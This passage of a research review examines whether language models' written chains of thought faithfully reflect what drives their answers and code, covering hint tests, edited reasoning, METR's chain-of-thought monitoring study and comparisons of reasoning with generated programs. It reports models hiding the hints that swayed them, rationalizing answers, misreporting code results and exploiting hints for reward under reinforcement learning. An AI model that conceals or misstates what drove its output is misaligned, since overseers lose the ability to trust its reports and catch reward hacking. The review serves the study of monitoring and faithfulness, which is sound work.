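Suppose a programmer asks whether to store some records in a list or a set, and mentions that a colleague prefers sets. The model writes a chain in which the advantages of order and speed are evenly balanced, then answers "set" because of the colleague's preference. Someone who reads only the chain would think both answers equally likely, so H(A | C) is 1 bit. Someone who also reads the prompt and knows that the model defers to colleagues would expect "set", so I(P; A | C) is also 1 bit. The chain is therefore neither sufficient nor complete. It could still be necessary if the model would have answered "list" after a chain that contained a decisive reason for lists.

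A chain can also be sufficient without being necessary. For example, it might argue for a set and recommend one, but the model would still have answered "set" if someone had replaced the chain with an argument for lists. If a model picks its answer at random regardless of what it reads, even a useless chain counts as complete because the prompt adds nothing.

Entropy can't be negative, so I(P; A | C) can't be larger than H(A | C), and a chain that settles the answer is automatically complete. The three properties are therefore not quite logically independent, although Jia and colleagues call them so. If the colleague's preference leads the model to write a one-sided argument for sets that never mentions the colleague, and the model then follows that argument, the chain meets all three requirements without revealing what prompted it. Barez and colleagues would call the same chain incomplete,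 because they want it to disclose the relevant causes. Much of the dispute over tests of chain of thought is about chains like this one.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real model. Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency from how uncertain a second model is about the answer after reading the chain. They prefer to estimate the other two properties from gradients, which show whether the answer is more sensitive to small changes in the prompt or in the chain. They tried the estimates on two models that answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA with misleading hints in the prompt. When a hint changed the answer, the chain acknowledged the hint 89.4 percent of the time for Qwen3-8B and 54.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

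The entropy and gradient estimates also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but an estimate of necessity that hid the chain from the answer gave the opposite ranking. Comparing two models is a weak check, since a worthless estimate has an even chance of ranking them correctly. This comparison also uses the acknowledgement of hints as the standard of faithfulness, which is disputed. Jia and colleagues then used the gradient estimates in training experiments, including one on code repair.

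### Changing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested necessity directly. They took a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic and eight sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as school science, algebra and logic. None of the tasks involved writing code. The chains averaged four sentences, and the researchers changed them in four ways:

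- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots.
- They had a model reword the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, then let the original model continue.

In one question, 30 percent of a population own a television, and 24 percent of those owners own at least four televisions. In its original chain of thought, the model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. Its answer depended on the written arithmetic.

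This dependence varied a lot between tasks. The chain changed the answer to more than 60 percent of the algebra questions, but to less than 10 percent of the questions in three sets of school science. Without a chain, the model got 28 percent of the algebra questions right and between 82 and 96 percent of the science questions, so it may have relied on the chain mainly for tasks it did poorly on without one. Relying on the chain didn't always improve accuracy much. The logic questions were second only to algebra in how much the answers depended on the chain, yet accuracy on them rose by only one percentage point.

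Replacing the written reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy, which agrees with the earlier control experiment by Wei and colleagues. Rewording the reasoning made little difference on almost every task, so the choice of words probably didn't encode hidden information that was useful to the model.

Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than it changed those of the largest model. In a separate experiment with addition problems, models relied less on the chain when they were larger or the sums were easier. One model may therefore need written steps for a question that another can answer without them. These are old models with short chains, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens.

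Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be accurate, so a chain the model didn't need isn't necessarily false. Even when the model does need the chain to reach its answer, the chain can omit a cause, as in the example of the colleague who prefers sets. Editing the chain doesn't reveal such omissions, because the researcher changes only what the model wrote.

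### The hint test

To test whether a chain of thought omits a cause of the answer, researchers need to know that cause in advance, so they add one to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using difficult reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard, none of which required writing a program. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the correct answer to every worked example was in the same position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points for GPT-3.5, and the chains supported the wrong answers without any mention of what had been added.

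Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, carries out the test in four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If the model changes its answer to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. In those cases only, a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the chain acknowledges the hint.

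The result is a verbalization rate:

verbalization rate = chains that acknowledge an influential hint / answers that the hint changed

If hints change 300 of 1,000 answers, and the chains of thought for 120 of those 300 acknowledge the hint, the rate is 40 percent. The rate excludes the other 700 chains, even those that mention a hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, using questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Young reports that the verbalization rate was 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful chains were longer than faithful ones, so brevity alone does not explain why hints were left out. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for a higher reward, their chains mentioned the hints less than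 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the test with twelve models whose weights are publicly available and 498 questions from the same two collections. Hints added as text changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7 percent of the chains. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size. A second classifier searched for keywords and referred chains without a match to three other models. The two classifiers often disagreed:

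| Content of the hint | Answers changed | Verbalization rate, Claude as judge | Verbalization rate, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question include an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
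| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The difference for the professor hint is large because the classifiers looked for different things. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to judge whether the chain relied on the hint. If a chain contains the professor's opinion, a plan to check it independently, and then an argument for the same answer, the keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement, but Claude might not. A verbalization rate therefore depends on what the classifier counts as an acknowledgement.

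The measured rate also depends on the wording of the hint. Young measured 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a more lenient judge may all have contributed. Comparisons between models within one study are more informative than any single percentage.

Some changed answers may also have nothing to do with the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports this problem with an earlier version of the test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on GPQA without hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the right answers, the test would have counted these 16 changes as caused by the hint, and the chains would have looked unfaithful for not mentioning it.

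Young's hints point to wrong answers, and the models ran at their least random setting, so fewer answers should match the hints by accident. Accidental matches could still distort the results for hints that changed answers less often. Each type of hint appeared in 5,976 runs. If 3 percent of those runs switched to the hinted answer by chance, that would be about 179 cases, or 28 percent of the changes attributed to the earlier-conversation hint but only 6 percent of those attributed to the stolen answer key. Chance could therefore explain part of the difference between the two hints' verbalization rates.

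Young also found, by a rough keyword count, that about 87.5 percent of the chains acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the models may have left out their sources because the question asked only for one of four options. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

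In one small test, researchers gave GPT-4o 500 multiple-choice maths questions, with and without a suggested answer, and had it either reason in ordinary language or write and run Python. The model was more accurate with Python, but the suggested answers lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points either way, from 88.2 to 83 percent in ordinary language and from 95.8 to 90.7 percent in Python.

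Usually the code was right and the model misreported its result. For one question, the program correctly calculated a probability of about 0.0452, but GPT-4o reported it as the suggested answer, 51/3448, which is about 0.0148. Less often, the code itself was wrong. In one case it treated two dependent events as independent and produced the suggested answer of 1/2 instead of 7/20. The code made the first error easy to catch, because readers could compare the program's output with the fraction. But these were maths questions, so the test can't show how hints affect the reasoning behind a program that the user actually wants.

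### Contradictory answers without a hint

Ordinary users rarely plant false hints, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. They asked 15 models pairs of factual questions that reverse a comparison, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The correct answer is yes for exactly one question in each pair.

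Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that the comparison makes no sense for places on different continents, and again answered no. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99 percent of the time and to the second 63 percent of the time.

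Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each question in 4,834 pairs of questions. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors fit the model's general tendency to answer yes or no to similar questions. By this standard, 13.49 percent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

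These percentages are not comparable with those from hint tests. They are shares of all question pairs, including those where no bias affected the answer, whereas a verbalization rate covers only cases where a hint influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could therefore fail to mention most of the hints that influenced its answers and still almost never contradict itself on ordinary questions.

Some of the contradictions may come from how the model recalls facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs (the median across eight models), only the facts were inconsistent. For instance, a model might give a film two different release dates depending on the order of the question. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model chooses facts to suit an answer it is already biased towards, but the wording of the question may instead affect which date it recalls. If the model then reasons from that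 date, the chain correctly includes an important cause of the answer, though not why the model recalled the wrong date. Cases where the model keeps the facts and changes its argument are better evidence of rationalization, and made up a median of 18 percent of the unfaithful pairs.

A second experiment used 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n ≥ 2, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. In a separate chat, the same model identified this step as invalid.

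The chain is unfaithful because it presents what looks like a guess as a careful examination. The gap in the proof alone would not make it unfaithful. Such shortcuts were less common in reasoning models than in ordinary models from the same companies. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that bad reasoning in a chain is a warning sign about the answer, but that a chain is less useful for certifying an answer because even good reasoning may leave something out.

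### Whether an omission makes a chain unfaithful

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that people read too much into such results. According to the post, Turpin and colleagues approximately held the chain constant while changing the bias, because none of the chains mentioned the bias. If so, their experiment shows that the bias affected the answer without going through the chain. But two chains that both omit the bias can still differ in everything else. If the bias leads the model to argue for a different answer, it may affect the answer through the chain.

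Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured these two routes separately. They gave hints to three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on science and general-knowledge questions. For the chains that didn't mention the hint, they combined prompts and chains from different runs and recorded p, the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hint, old chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

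indirect effect = p(no hint, new chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

The old chain comes from the run without the hint, and the new chain from the run with it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the old chain and no hint, 0.30 with the old chain and the hint, and 0.35 with the new chain and no hint. The direct effect is then 0.20 (0.30 − 0.10), and the indirect effect is 0.25 (0.35 − 0.10). When the hint came from a professor, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in every model and on every task. The chains therefore carried part of the hint's influence even though they didn't mention it.

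They conclude that many chains that fail the hint test are incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether the written argument affected the answer, but it is little help to someone who wants to know whether the professor's hint did, because the argument leaves out the hint's influence. A programmer who suspects that the visible tests shaped a program has the same problem. A chain that leads to the code without mentioning the tests would be part of the cause and still mislead the programmer.

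Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models would mention more hints if they had more room to explain their answers. They adapted pass@k, which measures success in k attempts at a programming problem, to calculate the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. With the professor hint and k = 16, this chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but below 0.5 for the two Llama models. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance for two less conspicuous kinds of hint.

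They expected the score to stay flat as more chains were sampled if the omissions were unfaithful, but it must rise if a model has any chance of mentioning the hint. If each chain had an independent 13 percent chance of mentioning it, the score for 16 chains would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A user who reads a single chain would still see no mention of the hint 87 percent of the time. The experiment on direct and indirect effects is much better evidence for their position.

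### Reasoning that the model has to write down

METR asks instead whether a chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model. It treats the chain as a scratchpad and expects it to be most informative when the model can't do the task without one. A model can copy the letter A from a hint without writing anything down, so tests with the usual hints provide little evidence about more complicated reasoning.

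To test whether written reasoning reveals what caused an answer, METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems that the models had failed to solve in ten attempts, along with clues of varying difficulty. One clue was a software change log that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To use it, a model had to count the phrase's 54 characters and add 4,002 to get 4,056. The answers were whole numbers, often large ones, so a model was unlikely to guess them.

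METR judged the chains by two standards. Strict faithfulness requires the chain to mention the clue. Relaxed faithfulness requires it only to show every major step of working the clue out, even if it misstates where the information came from. In METR's example, a chain attributes the numbers to a dream but does the arithmetic that the clue requires. The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even with complex clues, but METR found only three plausible failures of the relaxed standard in 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning.

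METR also gave another model, o3, the problem, the chain and the answer, but not the original prompt, and had it judge whether the first model had used a clue. It detected 99.3 percent of the runs in which the first model had used a clue, and correctly judged that it hadn't in 96.2 percent of the others. The chains often didn't mention very easy clues, but o3 still detected 99 percent of the runs that used them, on average.

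The detector may have had an unfair advantage because the runs with clues used problems too hard for the model, while the runs without clues used problems it could sometimes solve. A chain that made no progress and then suddenly produced the right number would have looked suspicious. METR also used an unnatural prompt to get the models to follow clues, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 usually ignored them otherwise. METR acknowledges both limitations.

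The error rates also matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1 run in 100 uses a clue. In 10,000 runs, the detector would correctly flag about 99 of the 100 that did, and wrongly flag about 376 of the 9,900 that didn't. Only about a fifth of its warnings would be right. The detector could still save a lot of work for someone who checks each warning, but a single warning wouldn't justify accusing a model of cheating.

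METR doesn't expect chains of thought to reveal simple influences, such as flattery or bias in reading a CV. It argues that they are informative about behaviour that takes several steps to plan, and it expects this to include many forms of reward hacking because they involve writing complicated code. But its experiment tested only maths problems, and some reward hacking needs hardly any planning. For example, returning a fixed answer for a test in the prompt may take no more reasoning than copying the letter A.

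### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests will stop working as models improve, because better models follow fewer hints and leave researchers with fewer cases to examine. The models in Young's study still followed between 20 and 45 percent of the hints on average, so this hasn't happened yet, at least with explicit hints. Mayne and colleagues' own measure, the normalized simulatability gain, doesn't need the model to make a mistake. It is the share of an observer's prediction errors that an explanation removes, so if an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30.

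The study used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, six of them tables of facts about people, such as patients, employees or bank customers. A model answered a yes-or-no question about one case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a second case that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The gains of 11 to 37 percent across the 18 models are therefore evidence of fidelity to behaviour on yes-or-no questions about tabular data, and may not extend to programs.

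Despite the average gains, about 5 to 15 percent of each model's explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The average gain was 43 percent for questions about diabetes but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse, with a gain of −30 percent.

Part of the gain also comes from reducing the observers' tendency to predict changes that don't occur. Without an explanation, they predicted a changed answer in 17 to 39 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With one, they did so in 12 to 20 percent. An explanation could have this effect without containing anything specific to the model, just by making the model's first answer seem better founded.

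Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 percent for the Gemma 3 models. They attribute the difference to a model's privileged knowledge of itself. The difference is consistent across all five model families, but it is small. Most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply without access to the first model's reasoning.

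The main results also concern the explanations in the models' answers, not their chains of thought. Mayne and colleagues could compare the two for the Qwen 3 models, and the chains of thought gave smaller gains. The chains were more than five times as long as the explanations, so the observers may have had trouble finding the relevant parts.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, bring this kind of test closer to programming. They had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts, propose a cause, and edit the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing this function:

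```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made this error in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names `max` and `min` instead of working through the arithmetic. In another investigation, a model converting a program to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same in other MATLAB tasks the agent tried, but never in R or JavaScript.

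These findings explain behaviour, not internal computation, and the models in both cases answered without a chain of thought. But the method doesn't depend on planted hints, and results from planted hints may not generalise well to other causes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points in the hint setting but by only 2 on more general benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues also ran their own search on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought.

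## Agreement between written reasoning and the code that follows

Readers can compare a program with the written reasoning at many points, but a multiple-choice answer is a single letter and allows only one comparison. For example, if the reasoning includes a check for an empty list, readers can see whether the code contains that check. Several research teams have evaluated reasoning and code side by side, mostly to find out why generated programs fail, and their results are also relevant to fidelity.

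A mismatch between a plan and the code that follows shows that the plan did not determine that part of the code, but a match does not show that the plan had any effect. For example, a model might write a plan to average the two middle values of an even-length list, then write code that returns the upper one. The plan may still have determined other parts of the code, such as the decision to sort. If the code does return the average, the plan may have led to that line, or the model may have memorised the standard solution and would have written it after any plan.

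### Sound reasoning with faulty code, and the reverse

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, gave 341 Python tasks to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these tasks, 230 came from CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from open-source projects, and 111 from SWE-bench, where the models had to add features to existing software. This gave 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code. Only 210 of the programs passed their tests. Annotators judged whether the reasoning was correct, with these results:

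| | Code passed | Code failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judged correct | 185 | 56 | 241 |
| Reasoning judged faulty | 25 | 757 | 782 |
| Total | 210 | 813 | 1,023 |

The paper states that the code was wrong in 18.5 percent of cases with correct reasoning, but its counts give 23.2 percent (56 of 241), and it doesn't explain the difference. It also states that 11.9 percent of passing programs followed faulty reasoning, which matches its counts (25 of 210).

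Correct chains of thought led to failing code far more often on SWE-bench (44 of 59, or 75 percent) than on CoderEval (12 of 182, or 7 percent). Adding a feature to existing software often requires coordinated changes in several files, so the model has many chances to make mistakes even with a sound plan. All 25 passing programs with faulty reasoning came from CoderEval. Gemini wrote 18 of them, o1 wrote 7 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote none.

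Zhang and colleagues give no worked example of either mismatch. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of sound reasoning followed by faulty code. The task was to find the second smallest element of a list, and the plan included a check for special cases, such as a list of identical elements. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote the main loop but left out the check, so its function would return infinity instead of `None` for [2, 2]. A larger model in the same family included the check when given the same plan.

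A model might also write correct code after a wrong plan. Asked to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, it might plan a loop that stops before n, then write `sum(range(1, n + 1))`. For n = 4, the plan gives 6 and the code correctly gives 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models correct such errors from their own knowledge. If so, something other than the written plan determined the code.

The 25 cases may not all be of this kind. The annotators also counted redundant steps as a fault, and a program can carry out a redundant step and still pass. In one example, the reasoning included a step to add a feature to a class that would have inherited it anyway. The 56 failures after correct reasoning may not all be departures from the plan either, since a program can follow its plan and still crash because the model left out a library import.

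The verdicts on reasoning and code agree in 92 percent of the pairs. Most of the code failed and the annotators judged most of the reasoning faulty, so two unrelated verdicts with the same totals would agree in about 66 percent. Some of the remaining agreement probably arose because the annotators could see the reference solution and the error messages when they judged the reasoning behind a failed program, so they knew it had failed. For DeepSeek-R1 on CoderEval, they judged the reasoning correct for all 70 passing programs and faulty for all 160 failing ones.

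The faults may have been hard to see without that help. When Zhang and colleagues asked the three models to find the faulty reasoning on CoderEval, the best model working alone found 8.75 percent of it, and the models found at most 43.9 percent when they debated each other. The models may also be poor critics.

### When reasoning and code fail together

Zhang and colleagues traced 53.6 percent of the quality problems to the prompt and 40.1 percent to the reasoning. In one task, the function had to check whether an optimisation module written in C was available, but the prompt never named the module. The model used a placeholder name and failed the test. No reasoning could have supplied the right name, so the omission would have made both the reasoning and the code fail even if the code had not used the reasoning. Much of the agreement in the table could have a common cause of this kind.

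Another prompt asked for a function that removes the trailing path separator from each string in a list, without saying what to do if a string ends in two. The reasoning repeated the instruction to remove the trailing separator. The code used Python's `rstrip`, which removes all of them, so it would turn `c//` into `c`, while a program that removed only one would return `c/`. Both programs fit the reasoning, so the code agrees with the reasoning but isn't determined by it.

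Of the problems in the reasoning, 59.7 percent involved requirements that the prompt left implicit, such as handling boundary values or exceptions, and 35.8 percent involved requirements that it stated. One prompt asked for a function that writes a configuration file and creates any missing directories. The model's plan included checking for an existing file, writing the new one and setting its permissions, but not creating the directories. If the program also lacks this step, the plan correctly predicts the failure and is to some degree faithful to behaviour. This doesn't show that the first omission caused the second, because the model may have failed to account for the same phrase in the prompt both times.

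The two verdicts can also hide mismatches. Suppose the reasoning leaves out the step of creating the directories, but the code creates them and fails because of a misspelled variable. This case would appear in the table as faulty reasoning with faulty code, even though the code does not repeat the mistake in the reasoning. To measure agreement properly, annotators would have to compare each reasoning step with the corresponding lines of code.

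### Human ratings of numbered steps

Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, had 21 graduate students judge the reasoning in more detail. The students rated the reasoning of six models on 100 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python problems that use many libraries. Fourteen of the tasks came from the benchmark's hard set. Three students rated each task, and their scores were consistent with one another.

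The students read the models' reasoning as numbered steps, about six per task. Xue and colleagues told every model to use this format because raw chains of thought are long and hard to follow. They did so even for DeepSeek-R1, which already returns its reasoning separately from its answer. A model trained to reason at length could have worked out its solution before writing these steps, which would then be a summary for the reader. The ratings therefore apply to the numbered steps, which may differ from the text the model used to solve the problem.

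The most common fault was overlooking edge cases, which the raters found in 32 percent of the 600 accounts. Just over half of these omissions were missing input checks. In one task, the model had to convert scores to numbers, rank grades and compute the correlation between them. Its five steps covered all of this but didn't include handling for missing columns or scores that aren't numbers. The next most common fault was redundancy, at 23 percent. Logical inconsistencies affected 7.5 percent of the accounts.

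Completeness was the share of the task's requirements that the steps addressed. The scores were high even for models that failed most of the tasks:

| Model | Average completeness | Passed, 86 ordinary tasks | Passed, 14 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.994 | 41.9% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.989 | 37.2% | 14.3% |
| o3-mini | 0.977 | 55.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.958 | 29.1% | 21.4% |
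| QwQ | 0.903 | 39.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.830 | 27.9% | 14.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 failed 66 of the 100 tasks, although its written reasoning had an average completeness score of 0.989. If each incomplete piece of reasoning had missed a tenth of the requirements, that average would mean that only 11 were incomplete. Most of its failing programs must therefore have come with reasoning that the raters considered complete or nearly so. Across all the models, less complete reasoning was weakly associated with more failures (a rank correlation of −0.22 on the hard tasks and −0.10 on the others).

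This could mean that the code often departed from the steps, but the ratings can't establish that because the students saw only the task descriptions and the reasoning, not the programs. A step such as "compute the correlation" addresses a requirement without specifying how to do it, and the error may lie in what the step leaves open. The high scores show that the reasoning looked complete to readers, so they measure its plausibility.

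A small follow-up experiment shows that reasoning can be rated highly even when the code that follows fails its tests. Xue and colleagues took 26 tasks on which o3-mini had failed after problematic reasoning and had the model revise its reasoning. When they told it what kind of fault to fix, the revised reasoning scored 0.988 for completeness and a perfect 1.0 for logical consistency, but only one of the 26 programs passed its tests. Without this guidance, the scores were slightly lower and again one program passed.

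### What reasoning prompts do to accuracy

Wei and colleagues found that worked steps greatly improved answers to arithmetic problems. The effect on code was less clear. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *CodeCoT*, observed that a program could follow the logic of the model's written reasoning and still not run. In one case, a model asked for code to return the positive numbers in a list wrote the right loop and condition, but misplaced quotation marks made the file invalid.

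With ChatGPT, adding a chain of thought to a prompt with examples raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 67.7 to 69.5 percent, or three more problems out of 164. Huang and colleagues attributed 36 percent of the remaining failures to "syntax errors", a label they used for any failure other than a wrong result, including crashes while running. Their own method had the model write tests, run the code and repair it using the error messages. This raised the score to 79.3 percent, with most of the gain coming from combining the reasoning with feedback from execution.

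Structured chain of thought prompts the model to plan in sequences, branches and loops, the building blocks of programs, to bring its reasoning closer to the code. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the method solved 60.6 percent of HumanEval problems, more than ChatGPT without examples (57.3 percent) but less than ChatGPT with ordinary examples and no reasoning.

Jin and colleagues compared several kinds of reasoning on six Python benchmarks and six newer models, including GPT-5. Telling the models to think step by step lowered the average score from about 54 to 52 percent. The four stronger models got worse. The two Qwen3 models fell furthest on BigCodeBench, from 31.8 to 14.2 percent. The two weakest models, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, both improved by about one point. These gains are based on the individual benchmark scores, because the paper appears to have swapped the two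 models' averages.

The effect of reasoning prompts depends on a model's training as well as its size. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues found that these prompts raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by 13.4 percentage points but significantly lowered the score of the version trained to follow instructions.

Plans written by other models did better in the experiments of Jin and colleagues. Hierarchical plans raised the average to 57.6 percent, structured plans to 56.7 percent and long exploratory reasoning to 58.9 percent. GPT-5-Mini wrote the hierarchical and structured plans, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the exploratory reasoning. When GPT-3.5 writes better code from such a plan, a stronger model has already done part of the problem-solving, so we can learn little from the gain about reasoning that GPT-3.5 would write for itself.

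### Why better code doesn't make the reasoning faithful

Jin and colleagues describe the value of reasoning with a formula from information theory:

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

X is the task, C is the reasoning, Y is the correct code, and H again measures uncertainty. The formula measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the correct code when the task is already known.

This quantity concerns the usefulness of the reasoning, because Y is the code the model should write. Fidelity concerns the code it does write, so a faithful account of a mistake could have no value by this measure. Jin and colleagues infer the quantity from the share of programs that pass rather than measuring it. Strictly, it would be zero, because the model computes its reasoning from the task, its fixed parameters and some random choices, so the reasoning can't contain any information about the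 correct code that wasn't already in those inputs. It can only make that information easier to use.

A change in accuracy in either direction, such as the fall on BigCodeBench, shows that asking for reasoning made a difference. But reasoning can affect code without describing how the model arrived at it. A chain that mentions the right library might help only because the name is now in the text, while the argument around it has no effect. A chain can also improve the code while omitting a decisive influence on it, such as the visible tests.

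Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, provide the clearest reason for caution. They trained models on examples that contained both code and reasoning, and varied which came first. They report that training models to write the code first and explain it afterwards improved performance by a relative 9.86 percent through the change in order alone, which would take a model from 50 to about 55 percent. The reasoning in the training examples may have taught these models something useful about programming, but the explanation they write for a user cannot influence the code because they write it afterwards.

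*BashCoder-R1* (2026) trains a model to write Unix command-line scripts. It puts the plan before the code, arguing that reasoning written afterwards would be useless for auditing the code. A developer may therefore have to choose between the order that gives better code and the order that allows the reasoning to influence it. Putting the plan first makes that influence possible but does not guarantee it. The training examples pair plans with scripts that follow from them, so the model could learn to use the plan, or it could learn to produce a matching plan and script from the task description.

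### Changing the reasoning before the code is written

A more direct approach is to apply the causal relevance test of Barez and colleagues to code by changing the reasoning and checking whether the program changes.

Xue and colleagues asked models to retry tasks they had failed, using 10 to 100 percent more reasoning steps. This sometimes helped, but more steps were not consistently better. On the ordinary tasks, the two Gemini models improved most with 50 to 60 percent more steps and DeepSeek-R1 with about 80 percent more, while o3-mini hardly changed. In one case, going from six steps to nine added a check for a missing file, a restriction to numeric columns and an early return for an empty table, and the new program passed.

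For tasks that a model had solved, the researchers asked it to use fewer reasoning steps. Cutting 10 to 30 percent of the steps often did no harm on ordinary tasks, but most models failed on hard tasks after a cut of only 10 percent. One program failed after the model reduced its reasoning from seven steps to four. The shorter reasoning no longer mentioned reading the input file or writing the output.

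These examples may be evidence that the code follows the steps. But Xue and colleagues prompted the model again with a different target length instead of editing the text, so the new instruction could have changed both the steps and the code. Results would also vary by chance with the length unchanged, and they report no repeat runs of that kind. If a model solves a certain task in 20 percent of its attempts, ten new attempts after a failure will include at least one success 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it solves another task in 80 percent of its attempts, a fifth of its successes will turn into failures on the next run even if the steps aren't cut. The results on hard tasks are especially uncertain because each model had solved only about two to five of them.

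Jin and colleagues changed the content and kept the template. They gave the same models structured plans from GPT-5-Mini or from a much weaker model with 7 billion parameters, and had them solve HumanEval problems in 12 programming languages. The average success rate was about 72 percent without a plan, 69 percent with the weaker plans and 77 percent with the stronger ones. Reasoning of either kind gave the models extra text to work with, but only the stronger plans helped, so the content made a difference. (The stronger plans were also longer, at 380 tokens on average against 150.)

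The effect depended on the model given the plan. Over all 12 languages, GPT-3.5 solved about 56 percent of the problems with the weaker plans and 71 percent with the stronger ones. GPT-5 solved about 81 and 84 percent, and did best with no plan, at about 86 percent. A model that can already solve a problem seems to depend less on the plan's content. Lanham and colleagues found something similar for school science questions, most of which their model could answer without reasoning.

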